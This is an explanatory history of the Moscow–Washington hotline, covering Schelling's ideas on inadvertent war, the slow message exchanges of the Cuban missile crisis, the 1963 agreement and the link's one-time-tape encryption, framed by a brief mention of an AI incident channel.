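# The Moscow–Washington hotline since 1963 and what it shows about crisis channels for AI

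## What a crisis hotline is for

A hotline is a dedicated communication link that two governments keep ready for crises. The best-known one, officially called the Direct Communications Link, joins Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963 and opened it that August, and it has stayed in service since. It carries text and has never been a telephone. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives its purpose as connecting the two heads of government in an emergency, to lower the risk of a nuclear exchange through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. Other pairs of states have since set up similar links, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open one for warnings about serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI).

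In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Steven Miller credits the idea of a hotline to Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who studied how enemies bargain. Schelling noticed that some people were astonished that the 1963 link did not already exist, since anyone could by then telephone across a continent. He replied in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966) that heads of government may have no quick way to reach each other unless somebody has thought to provide one. The blog Isegoria reproduces the passage in *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026).

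### The war that neither side wants

Two states with large nuclear arsenals have little to gain from attacking each other on purpose, because each expects the other to strike back with whatever survives. By the early 1960s, as Miller explains, this made a planned attack look unlikely. Officials were more afraid of inadvertent war, which neither side intends and which arises from accident, misreading or loss of control. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes how such a war could begin if one country mistook a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for an attack.

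Something close to this happened in November 1961. The headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, lost its telephone and telegraph lines to NORAD, the command that watched for an attack. The lines supposedly ran by independent routes, so losing them all at once looked like enemy action. Crews at bomber bases across the country started their engines and waited for orders. The headquarters then reached a bomber already in the air near Thule, in Greenland, whose crew radioed the warning station there and reported that no attack had taken place. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the lines failed because a motor had overheated at a relay station in Colorado that all the routes passed through.

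"Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," wrote Schelling (1960) in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. He argued that the advantage of going first could push a leader from an accident to a decision for war. If a surprise attack could destroy a country's bombers on the ground, its leader must use them quickly or risk losing them. When he sees an ambiguous signal, he compares a war he starts now with a worse one he fails to start in time, rather than with peace. He also knows that his rival is making the same comparison, and that the rival knows he is, so fear of an attack gives each of them a reason to attack. If an hour's head start gave no advantage, both could wait for better evidence.

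Schelling's main remedy in that essay was weapons that could survive a first strike, because a country that has them can wait instead of rushing to attack. This matters for hotlines because a message can help only in the time between the alarm and the decision, and the link doesn't lengthen that time unless the message persuades someone to wait.

Escalation is the step-by-step growth of a dispute into a more dangerous one. Schelling's example, in an extract in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), was the summer of 1914, when railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Attribution is working out who or what caused an event, and whether anyone ordered it. A shell fired by a nervous sergeant does the same damage as one ordered by a president. In a working paper of December 1962, which Miller summarises, American officials stressed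 that accidents and unauthorised acts can look deliberate, and that in a crisis a mistaken judgement "may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response".

### Preventing, limiting and ending a war

After the Cuban missile crisis, in which some messages took as long as seven hours according to Time magazine, leaders mostly wanted a way to stop the next crisis from turning into a war. Strategists, above all Schelling, also saw communication between enemies as a way to limit and end a war if prevention failed.

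Prevention is the easiest use of a hotline to picture. Schelling thought it could help just to tell an enemy that an accident had occurred, ask him to keep still, and let him know that you too understood it as an accident. Suppose a fuel store explodes at a missile base and a neighbour's satellites detect the flash. The government that runs the base writes at once that the fire is an accident, that no missile has left the ground and that its bombers are staying where they are. The neighbour can see that the bombers haven't moved, so it decides to wait.

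Schelling described a less obvious problem that arises later in a crisis, which he called synchronised relaxation. Two rivals have put their forces on extraordinary alert, and both now realise that the emergency is over. Whoever stands down first is exposed to the other. Staying on alert is also dangerous, because accidents are more likely and people are quicker to see intent in them. The rivals need to agree quickly on a schedule for standing down together, and Schelling thought it equally important to have worked out beforehand what kind of schedule each could accept.

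Limiting a war requires limits that both sides understand. Enemies can settle on some of these without talking, by watching what the other side refrains from doing. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, pointed out that such unspoken limits have to be simple and obvious, such as using no nuclear weapons or not fighting beyond a certain border or line of latitude, so anything subtler has to be put into words. Suppose two navies are fighting over an island, and one leader writes to the other that her ships will attack any vessel within fifty kilometres of it and nothing elsewhere, as long as the enemy does the same. The enemy could not have guessed the figure of fifty from the pattern of the shooting. Schelling allowed that silent bargaining might be enough in some wars, but he saw no assurance that it would be enough in the next one, and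 he concluded that enemies should keep their channels open.

The difficulty is worst when governments are trying to end a war. Schelling expected any general nuclear war to begin reluctantly or by mistake, so both governments would want to get out of it almost from the first hour. Suppose that two countries have each destroyed one of the other's naval bases after a false warning. Both leaders want to stop, but neither dares to do so alone. One leader sends a message proposing that all firing cease at six that evening. He names the two submarines that may not receive the order in time and asks the other side not to fire back if one of them launches a missile, because a single late missile would otherwise restart the war.

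The evidence for the three jobs is uneven. Governments have used hotlines in crises, and historians can argue over what the messages achieved, but nobody has ever tried to limit or stop a nuclear war over one. Miller also quotes two older doubts about whether the Moscow–Washington link would still work during such a war. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might survive only the most limited nuclear exchange, and the strategist Desmond Ball judged in 1991 that its builders had not designed it for a war environment at all. Both judgements predate the present equipment. Ball concluded that the two governments should build a better link, since it would cost them almost nothing compared with what it might save.

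### Four instruments

People often use "hotline" for any arrangement by which rival governments warn each other. Four of these arrangements need separate names because they connect different people at different speeds.

| Instrument | Who speaks | How fast | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Heads of government, through operators and translators | Minutes to transmit, longer to draft and translate | Crises and military emergencies |
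| Back channel | A journalist, a trusted aide, or officials who meet in private | Hours or days, depending on when people can meet and report home | Offers, hints and concessions that a leader may want to disown |
| Notification system | Duty officers in permanently staffed offices | Before a planned event, or soon after an unplanned one | Facts in an agreed format, such as the date and area of a missile test |
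| Deconfliction line | Military staffs in the same theatre | At once, and often as a daily routine | Flight paths, ship movements and near-collisions |

A leaders' hotline is for use when a situation is already bad. Miller contrasts this with links between military staffs, which are meant to keep incidents small enough that no president has to hear of them. American and Russian forces in Syria had such a line and seem to have used it regularly, while the link between the two countries' leaders may go unused for years. Notification systems are also useful mainly on ordinary days. If a government announces every missile test in the same form and with the same notice, its rival has less reason to mistake one for an attack.

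A back channel lets governments communicate without officially saying anything, which the official instruments cannot do. If two governments are making a public show of not speaking, a message over the hotline would undermine it, but two aides could still talk privately. Miller also notes that ambiguity can sometimes help settle a dispute by leaving a leader room to back down without losing face. The drawback is that the person at the other end may not know whether the go-between really speaks for anyone.

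In practice the categories overlap. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents called for the United States and the Soviet Union to send some notifications, such as those of missile launches, over the leaders' hotline. Governments also signal outside all four categories. Schelling listed press conferences, leaks, remarks to third parties and, above all, governments' own actions.

### When a message helps

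In July 1962, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he planned a direct telephone line to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy said no, because the problem was a difference of viewpoint, not communications (Realtime 1960s, *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*). By December his own government was proposing a direct link. Kennedy had been partly right, because faster messages don't settle a dispute between two governments that understand each other perfectly but want incompatible things.

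A hotline can also make things worse. Miller describes it as simply a conduit, through which a government can send reassurance, threats or lies. Schelling took the oldest case in the literature from Xenophon, a Greek soldier and writer of the fourth century BC, and Isegoria reprints the passage. A Greek army was leaving Persia under the escort of a Persian one, and each watched the other's movements with suspicion. The Greek commander asked for a meeting and told his counterpart that frightened men had often struck first at people who meant them no harm, and that personal contact was the best way to end such misunderstandings. The Persians used the contact to kill the entire Greek leadership. Schelling thought the Greeks' mistake was to suppose that only trust can remove the danger of distrust. He did not conclude that enemies should avoid talking.

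A message over any of these instruments therefore helps only if the sender is informed, the receiver answers and the message is believable. Each actual case can be checked against these three conditions.

An informed sender knows the facts that the message reports, including who or what caused whatever has just happened. These facts can be hard to establish. If Moscow had asked during the false alarm of 1961 why American bombers had their engines running, Strategic Air Command could not have given a true explanation until it had found an aircraft to relay a question to Greenland. Staying informed is even harder when leaders communicate quickly. Miller observes that their exchanges can outpace reports from diplomats and intelligence officers, and can exclude most of the government. A leader may then send a reassurance that is honest but wrong, which the receiver cannot distinguish from a lie.

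An answering receiver is someone with authority who reads the message in time and responds. No agreement can guarantee one, because a leader can leave a hotline unused or a message unanswered, and may do so deliberately to apply pressure. The receiver must also be able to act. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear you, cannot understand you or cannot control himself. The same is true of a request, so asking a government to recall its ships achieves nothing if their captains no longer obey it.

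Writers differ most on the condition that the message be believable. An attacker who wanted ten more minutes would send the same reassurances as an innocent government with a fire at a missile base. Schelling argues in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the hardest part of dealing with an enemy is conveying one's own intentions, because nations have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. A 2014 Chatham House report, which Miller quotes, is pessimistic for this reason. It argues that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other to have an interest in resolving the crisis, and that such trust is scarcest in a crisis. Schelling had argued that the common interest in avoiding false alarm and panic "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that pretending to trust each other might even make that interest harder to see.

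The two positions are closer than they look, because the Chatham House paper asks for confidence in the other side's interests, and a leader can have that while thinking his rival a habitual liar. He only needs to believe that the rival does not want to lose his own cities. If he doubts even this, he has to rely on evidence. A claim about bombers that the receiver can check by radar is more useful than a paragraph of assurances. Schelling noted that ancient despots exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass, and that they deliberately exchanged spies so that authentic information could get through. For the nuclear age, he suggested that each country station observers on the other's soil. In an emergency, they would look at whatever their hosts invited them to see and report it home.

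In 1963 the hotline joined exactly two parties, each a government that controlled its own weapons. Khrushchev could say what Soviet missiles would do next because he commanded them. That control was never perfect. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott 2023) counts the control of others, along with accidents and self-control, among the sources of risk in a nuclear crisis. Schelling admired a thriller about control failing, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to force his country into war and the two governments bargain at the last minute. Even there, the runaway force belongs to one of the two governments on the line, which can tell the other whose it is and how it got loose. A government whose private companies build the dangerous technology may know less than that, and may hear of an accident after its rival does. Whether a crisis channel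 can still work in that setting, or with more than two parties, is disputed.

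## The Cuban missile crisis and its slow messages

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned from photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union was building bases for nuclear missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group of advisers, the Executive Committee, argued over whether to bomb the bases, invade the island or blockade it. On 22 October he demanded on television that Khrushchev remove the missiles, and announced a naval "quarantine" to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba, and privately let Khrushchev know that American missiles would soon leave Turkey.

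The silence of the first six days was deliberate, not a result of slow telegraphy. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wanted Kennedy to write to Khrushchev privately before taking any military action. Mullins (2013) recounts in *Embassy Moscow* that the idea had some support until Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, concluded that nobody could write such a letter without giving Khrushchev a chance to outmanoeuvre them. The American embassy in Moscow learned of the crisis only on 21 October, when it received an advance copy of Kennedy's speech. Ambassador Foy Kohler remembered the following week as a rush to translate, encode and deliver a dozen major messages, and his staff had no time to dwell on being in the middle of America's first target.

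### A week of messages

The table lists the main exchanges in Washington time, which was seven hours behind Moscow. Most of the times come from the Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, a volume in the series Foreign Relations of the United States. The times for 23 October come from the heading of Khrushchev's letter in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (Khrushchev 1962).

| Date | Message | Sent | Route | Received | Delay |
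|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct | Kennedy announces the quarantine | 7 p.m. | Television, with a letter to Khrushchev | Khrushchev had answered by 10 a.m. the next day | Under 15 hours, including his answer |
| 23 Oct | Khrushchev rejects the quarantine | 10 a.m. (date of the embassy's telegram) | US embassy in Moscow, then cable | 11:05 a.m. at the White House | About 1 hour |
| 26 Oct | A Soviet diplomat suggests terms | Lunchtime | The journalist John Scali | Before 7:45 p.m. | A few hours |
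| 26 Oct | Khrushchev's long private letter | 9:43 a.m. | Messenger to the US embassy, then cable | 6 p.m. (first part) to 9 p.m. (last part) | 8 to 11 hours |
| 27 Oct | Khrushchev demands the removal of missiles from Turkey | 10 a.m. | Radio Moscow | During the morning's meeting | Under 2 hours |
| 27 Oct | Robert Kennedy's warning | 7:45 p.m. | Meeting with the Soviet ambassador, then cable | Before Khrushchev's answer on 28 Oct | Overnight |
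| 27 Oct | Kennedy's reply to the private letter | 8:05 p.m. | Cable, with copies to the Soviet embassy and the press | The press had it before the cable left | None for the public copy |
| 28 Oct | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles | Morning | Radio Moscow | Kennedy's reply was out by 4:35 p.m. | Official text still missing at that hour |

The two leaders also exchanged letters on 24 and 25 October, in which neither gave ground.

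### Where the hours went

The private letter of 26 October took eleven and a half hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House. A messenger brought it to the embassy, in Russian, at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time. The staff had to translate it and put it into code, because anyone with access to the wires could read a plain telegram. They dated their telegram 7 p.m., a little over two hours later. The first part took another six hours to reach the State Department and the last part took nine, arriving at four in the morning Moscow time. The White House had the complete text at 9:15 p.m. Washington time.

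Much of this was due to length. The letter of 23 October had fewer than 300 words, and the embassy had cabled it in telegraph style, without small words such as "the" and "of". The letter of 26 October had nearly 3,000, so the embassy sent it in sections. Khrushchev had also put his proposal near the end, after long polemical passages about cannons and piracy. Anyone who read the first section at six o'clock had probably not yet seen the proposal.

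Hurried translation and a poor wire also introduced errors. The words "not without an" dropped out of a sentence in which Khrushchev credited Kennedy with understanding what war entails, and someone had to restore them later. English versions of the letter still differ on whether Khrushchev was offering a statement about the present or a promise. In the text that the Department of State prints, he offers to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba "are not carrying any armaments". In another copy, he offers to declare that they "will not carry any kind of armaments".

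Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his clerks would encode a report and then telephone Western Union, a commercial telegraph company, which sent a messenger on a bicycle to collect it. The embassy could only hope that he rode straight back to the office. A telegram from the Polish ambassador gives some idea of how long the rest of the journey took. *Telegram from Polish Embassy in Washington (Drozniak), 26 October 1962* (Drożniak, 1962) was sent at 11 p.m. and reached Warsaw at 7:25 the next morning. That is about three and a half hours if both times are local, and nearly eight and a half if they are not, before the clerks in Warsaw began decoding it.

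### The two letters

On the evening of Friday 26 October, Kennedy told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, by telephone that the prospect of trading the missiles for some guarantee to Cuba was "still so vague" that he couldn't say whether it was possible. A letter from Khrushchev pointing towards such a trade had been in the US embassy in Moscow since that morning, Washington time. The line to London garbled Macmillan's answers, but Kennedy had no comparable link to Moscow.

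Khrushchev's letter was emotional and rather loose. He denied that the weapons were offensive and compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that would only tighten if both men kept pulling. He proposed that the Soviet Union declare its ships free of arms and that the United States declare it would not invade Cuba. He wrote that Soviet military specialists would then no longer be needed on the island, but he did not say outright that he would remove the missiles.

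At 10 a.m. on Saturday, just as the Executive Committee was due to meet, Radio Moscow began broadcasting a second message. Kennedy read it to the room as the text came in. Khrushchev now explicitly offered to remove the missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey.

Asking Khrushchev which offer he meant could have taken most of a day, so the Americans guessed. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that hardliners in Moscow had published their preferred demands to spoil a private offer from more moderate colleagues. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, suspected a stalling tactic. Kennedy thought the rapid series of Russian proposals might be meant to shield the work on the missile sites. Intelligence analysts wrote that day that the Soviet leaders had probably come to expect early American action against the bases and had gone public to prevent it.

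The advisers weren't even sure of the order of events. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, noticed that the private letter contradicted a message from Khrushchev to U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, and wanted to know which had come first. His colleagues had to work back from the time the letter reached the Moscow embassy. When a rival changes his position, a government normally answers the later statement, and the slow cable had made it hard to tell which statement was later.

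Most of the advisers wanted to keep Turkey out of the reply. Bundy said that the United States must not appear to sell out an ally to serve its own interests, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wanted to treat the missiles in Turkey and Cuba as separate problems. The president was less sure. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were obsolete, and he thought it would look bad to attack Cuba to keep them. He also expected that if the reply did not mention Turkey, Khrushchev would ask again, and the United States would lose 24 hours while more of the missiles in Cuba became ready to fire.

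Robert Kennedy complained that a draft reply from Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, sounded as if the Russians had thrown the Americans off balance, whereas the State Department's draft simply accepted Khrushchev's offer. In the letter he sent that evening, President Kennedy built on the terms of Friday's letter and stated them more precisely than Khrushchev had. "As I read your letter", he wrote, the Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision, and the United States would end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion. He added that a settlement would let the two countries work towards a wider arrangement on the "other armaments" in the second letter, and that he was willing to consider, with his allies, proposals on NATO.

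Kennedy did not want to risk a nuclear war over obsolete missiles, and his public reply to Khrushchev hid his brother's private discussions with Dobrynin about Turkey. Mullins, following the historian Michael Dobbs, rejects the popular story that Kennedy outwitted Khrushchev by ignoring the second letter.

Thirty-four hours passed between the arrival of Friday's letter at the embassy and Kennedy's reply. Translation and transmission took about eleven of them, and Washington had the complete letter for the other twenty-three. If the letter had arrived instantly and the Americans had worked at the same pace, their reply would have gone out shortly before nine on Saturday morning, an hour before the broadcast. They might have replied even sooner, since dealing with the second message took up much of their Saturday. It is hard to say whether an early answer would have stopped Khrushchev from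 demanding more. It might have reassured him if he feared an attack, as the intelligence analysts believed, but it would have made little difference if he had simply decided that he could get more.

### Ways round the embassies

Both governments looked for quicker routes. On Friday Alexander Fomin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington, urgently asked John Scali of ABC News to lunch. Fomin asked whether the State Department would be interested in a deal. The Soviet Union would dismantle the bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade. At 7:45 that evening Scali returned with a message that the American government saw "real possibilities in this" and that time was very short. Fomin asked several times whether the message came from high up, and Scali said it came from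 very high places.

Fomin's terms seemed to fill the gap in Khrushchev's letter, because they included the removal of the bases. But Fomin was really Alexander Feklisov, a KGB officer. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, he said that the proposal had come from Scali, who was also there and denied it. If Feklisov was right, the Americans were using terms that nobody in Moscow had approved to interpret Khrushchev's letter. Kennedy had some sense of the problem, and told Macmillan that evening that the reports of Russian conversations were "rather unofficial and unreliable".

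Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin carried more weight, because each man clearly spoke for his government. They met at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. on Saturday. By Kennedy's account, he said that the Cubans were shooting at American planes and that the Americans would shoot back. He also said that the president would have to make decisions within 12 or possibly 24 hours, and that the United States needed a commitment by the next day that the bases would be removed. Dobrynin reported in *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* that Kennedy also remarked, as if in passing, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight".

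Dobrynin then asked about Turkey, and historians have argued over Robert Kennedy's answer. In a memorandum written three days later, Kennedy said he had ruled out any deal. But in a crossed-out sentence in the typescript, he recalled mentioning four or five months and saying he was sure that these matters could be resolved. American officials maintained that the Kennedys had promised nothing and had only told Dobrynin of an existing plan to remove the Jupiters, as the National Security Archive explains. The crossed-out sentence makes that account hard to accept in full. Mullins describes an arrangement that only five Americans knew about and that the president would have cancelled if Moscow had revealed it. Whether or not it was a deal, Khrushchev received an assurance that the president would not have given over the radio.

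Kennedy kept another route in reserve. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, disclosed in 1987 that Kennedy had told him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier of Columbia University. Cordier was to pass the statement to U Thant only on a signal from Washington, which never came. If he had received it, U Thant would have proposed trading the two sets of missiles as if the idea were his own.

Khrushchev's fastest route was the radio. On Sunday his foreign minister, Gromyko, told Ambassador Dobrynin to let Robert Kennedy know that a favourable answer would be broadcast that day (Gromyko, 1962, *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*). President Kennedy said he was answering the broadcast "even though the official text has not yet reached me" (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The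 White House gave his reply to the press at 4:35 p.m., and the telegram to Moscow followed twenty-eight minutes later.

Radio messages were public, though, and on Saturday this had done harm. Kennedy complained that the Russians had raised the Turkish missiles in the most difficult possible way, because he could no longer discuss them privately with the Turks. Before his meeting was over, the Turkish government had told the press that the proposal was inconceivable. The leaders had no way to communicate both quickly and privately. Robert Kennedy's talk with Dobrynin came closest, but Dobrynin still had to report it to Moscow by telegram.

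### Did the delay nearly cause a war?

The usual view is that slow messages made the crisis more dangerous, or at least could have. Miller argues that slow and confused communication increased the risk of escalation because neither leader could deal with the pressure for military action as it arose. Saturday's meetings support this argument. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later, unless the Soviet Union disarmed the missiles at once. McNamara, who wanted to be ready to fly 500 sorties on the first day, thought invasion had become almost inevitable. Another exchange of letters at Friday's speed could have taken most of the 24 hours Robert Kennedy had mentioned to Dobrynin.

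But Kennedy had set that deadline himself, and he kept putting off a fight. He did not retaliate that day for the loss of a U-2 over Cuba. He agreed that the navy should let a Soviet tanker, the *Graznyy*, through if it crossed the quarantine line. The unused message for U Thant would have given him another way out. The delay made the weekend more dangerous, but these decisions suggest that Kennedy would have extended the deadline rather than go to war because a telegram was late.

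A faster link would not have cleared up every misunderstanding. On 24 October, Kennedy believed that Khrushchev would try to run the quarantine. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev had ordered his ships to turn back before he sent that day's letter, and they turned more than 500 nautical miles from the line. Yet in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) defiantly accused the president of having "flung a challenge at us". An instant link would have delivered that message sooner, but the ships' movements were a better guide to what he intended.

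Slow communication can also help, because haste can be dangerous in itself, as Miller notes, and ambiguity can be useful. In 1962, the overlap between the two letters let Kennedy answer the offer he preferred, and the ten hours between Saturday's broadcast and his reply gave him time to hear objections and reject drafts. But most of his thinking time came from his own choices. He waited six days before telling Khrushchev that he knew about the missiles, and a hotline would not have obliged him to write sooner.

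No link between the leaders could have prevented some of the worst dangers of that Saturday. In his second letter Khrushchev assured Kennedy that Soviet officers controlled the missiles in Cuba, so nobody could use them by accident. On the same day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the U-2 with an anti-aircraft missile, without permission from Moscow, and killed its pilot. Robert Kennedy blamed the Cubans. Khrushchev could not have warned Washington, because he did not know the shot was coming. At sea, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo on board. One of the men aboard later said that the captain had ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, then calmed down. Other Soviet veterans have doubted the story. If it is true, the person who most needed a message was the captain, who was out of touch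 with Moscow.

Another incident seems well suited to a hotline. A second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error, and Soviet fighters took off from a base near Wrangel Island, in the Arctic. Kennedy knew the cause and could have explained it in a sentence. He decided to say nothing in public unless the Soviets did, and the summary of the meeting mentions no private explanation. That evening he also declined to approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the plane lost over Cuba.

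The eleven-hour delay in delivering Friday's letter probably did the most damage, because it left Kennedy a single night to answer before the terms changed. The lack of a quick way to pass on plain facts was nearly as bad. On Saturday, three days into the quarantine, Under Secretary of State George Ball pointed out that the Soviets did not know how far the zone extended. The *Graznyy* was then about 600 miles out, and McNamara wanted the navy ready to stop her by force. Kennedy had to ask U Thant to tell Soviet diplomats in New York where the line was. The missing official text on Sunday did no harm, because Kennedy had already learned what he needed to know from the broadcast. A White House planning paper dated Friday, 26 October, had already listed "direct communication facilities" between the two national command centres as something to negotiate with Moscow.

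## The 1963 agreement and how the link works

The White House planners who listed "direct communication facilities" in October 1962 were reviving an idea at least four years old. Peter George's thriller *Red Alert*, published in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant, features a direct telephone line between the American and Soviet leaders. Schelling later credited the book with making governments more aware of the need for one. Schelling suggested a real line to Henry Owen, a planner at the State Department, who persuaded his chief, Gerard Smith, and Smith argued for it inside the government. *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990) dates Schelling's proposal to 1961, while *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (Koop, 2012) dates it to 1958.

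Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, took the idea to the public. In March 1960 he printed an open letter to President Dwight Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were due to hold talks in Moscow that June. He asked them for a telephone line with interpreters on call day and night, and ended, "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" Thousands of readers joined a letter-writing campaign. Gorkin also lobbied Khrushchev, Kennedy and Richard Nixon in person, and all three publicly supported him. But in July 1962 Kennedy was still telling reporters that he had no plans for such a line.

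### Doubts in Washington

Thacher recounts that State Department officials did not want the president talking to the Soviet leader without their knowledge. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, organised a letter-writing campaign against the hotline.

The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) argued that a line between Washington and Moscow would be most useful if a single missile or bomber escaped control. The government that had lost it could warn the other, which would probably believe the warning because an attacker was unlikely to start with one weapon and announce it. The threatened country could then put its forces on alert instead of striking first in panic.

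An ambiguous radar warning was a harder case. In a draft of the memorandum, the CIA analysts saw no point in asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking, because his answer would prove nothing. They suggested that the president instead tell Khrushchev what had alarmed him and which precautions he was about to take, such as getting bombers into the air. This could help even if the president believed nothing Khrushchev said. If Khrushchev had ordered an attack, he might call it off, and if he hadn't, he would probably see the American alert as defensive.

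The analysts also feared that the line would cause political trouble. Governments often keep their intentions vague on purpose in a crisis, and a leader with a telephone could demand explanations that the other had good reason to withhold. Khrushchev might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory. West Germany's Konrad Adenauer and France's Charles de Gaulle might suspect that Washington and Moscow were settling NATO's business without them, and the Chinese would be suspicious of Moscow too.

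### Why it passed in 1963

The United States included better communication between leaders in its disarmament proposals in Geneva in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did the same in July, according to Atomic Archive. They reached no agreement at that stage because the Soviet Union would not separate the measure from its programme for general and complete disarmament.

The American paper of 12 December 1962 offered a set of measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted the communications link on its own. Negotiators met nineteen times between 6 May and 20 June, when Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, signed the memorandum. The link opened on 30 August.

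The crisis had therefore changed the Soviet terms more than the idea of a hotline. It had not made the two governments trust each other enough to disarm. On 8 April, three days after Tsarapkin's acceptance, the Czechoslovak delegate complained that talks on a nuclear test ban had produced nothing, and said that everything depended on the yearly number of on-site inspections (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting*, 1963). The West wanted inspections because a government might gain an advantage by testing in secret.

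A hotline avoided the dispute over inspections because it limited no weapons and each government could check that it worked by sending a message. Leaders could lie over it, as they already could by telegram. The limited test ban treaty signed that August also avoided the dispute, by not covering underground tests. Stelle told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the two agreements were the "initial breakthroughs" in their field.

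The restriction to two countries came late. The American and Soviet proposals of 1962 both included the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and the December paper referred to links between major capitals. Britain hinted in April 1963 that it would like to join the negotiations. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, American officials feared that France and others would then demand the same privilege, and that the "hot line" would become a "hot network" and lose much of its value.

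This objection was political rather than technical. Britain had its own nuclear weapons, so it too would have had actions to explain in an emergency. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) records that Moscow later agreed to separate links with Paris in 1966 and London in 1967. In 1963, two governments found it easiest to agree on a link between themselves, but that is weak evidence that a three-member link would have failed.

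### What the two governments promised

The memorandum has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. Each government is responsible for the link on its own territory (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). It must keep the link working continuously and promptly deliver any message from the other leader to its own head of government.

The annex provided for two circuits. The main one was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. The other was a radio circuit through Tangier, in Morocco, which carried the operators' own service messages and took over if the cable failed. The two countries swapped teleprinters free of charge, four sets each way with a year's spare parts, so that each could print messages in the other's language. The United States also supplied four cipher machines for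 the Moscow end, and the Soviet Union paid for them.

The agreement secures only one of the conditions for a useful message, which is that it will reach someone with authority. It does not require a leader in a crisis to send a message or answer one, and it sets no deadline for a reply. It also leaves "time of emergency" undefined. The Americans had argued in December that listing every suitable occasion in advance was neither necessary nor desirable, though they suggested reserving the link for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation.

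In September 1971 the two governments first agreed on particular occasions when one must notify the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* traces this to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where one working group dealt with accidents and another with improving the link. Under the accidents agreement, each government must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a nuclear weapon if it could create a risk of nuclear war. This includes an escaped missile or bomber, the case in which the CIA analysts had thought a warning would be believable. However, the government responsible for notifying the other still has to judge how serious the incident is, and may not want to admit it.

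### One message, step by step

Suppose in autumn 1963 Khrushchev wanted to warn Kennedy that a Soviet bomber had strayed off course. His staff would write the message in Russian and take it to the Moscow terminal. Soviet sources placed the terminal in the Kremlin, near Khrushchev's office, according to Realtime1960s' *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. But Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, told American journalists that it was across Red Square, in the Communist Party headquarters.

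An operator types the text on a teleprinter with Russian letters, which turns each character into five on-or-off signals. A cipher machine combines these with five random signals from a paper key tape. Where the two signals match, the machine sends a 0, and where they differ it sends a 1. If the character is 10110 and the tape reads 01101, the machine sends 11011. In Washington, a second machine with an identical tape performs the same operation on 11011 and gets 10110 back.

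An eavesdropper who records 11011 learns nothing about which character was sent. For each character on the keyboard, there is a stretch of tape that would have produced that signal, and every stretch is equally likely. The method is unbreakable if the tape is truly random, at least as long as the message and never reused. Operators destroyed each tape after use to prevent reuse.

The coded signals travel at 66 words a minute through Helsinki, Stockholm, Copenhagen and London, then under the Atlantic. At that rate, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October 1962 would have taken about 45 minutes to transmit rather than hours, and translators could have started on the first page before the last arrived. A warning about the bomber would take a minute or two.

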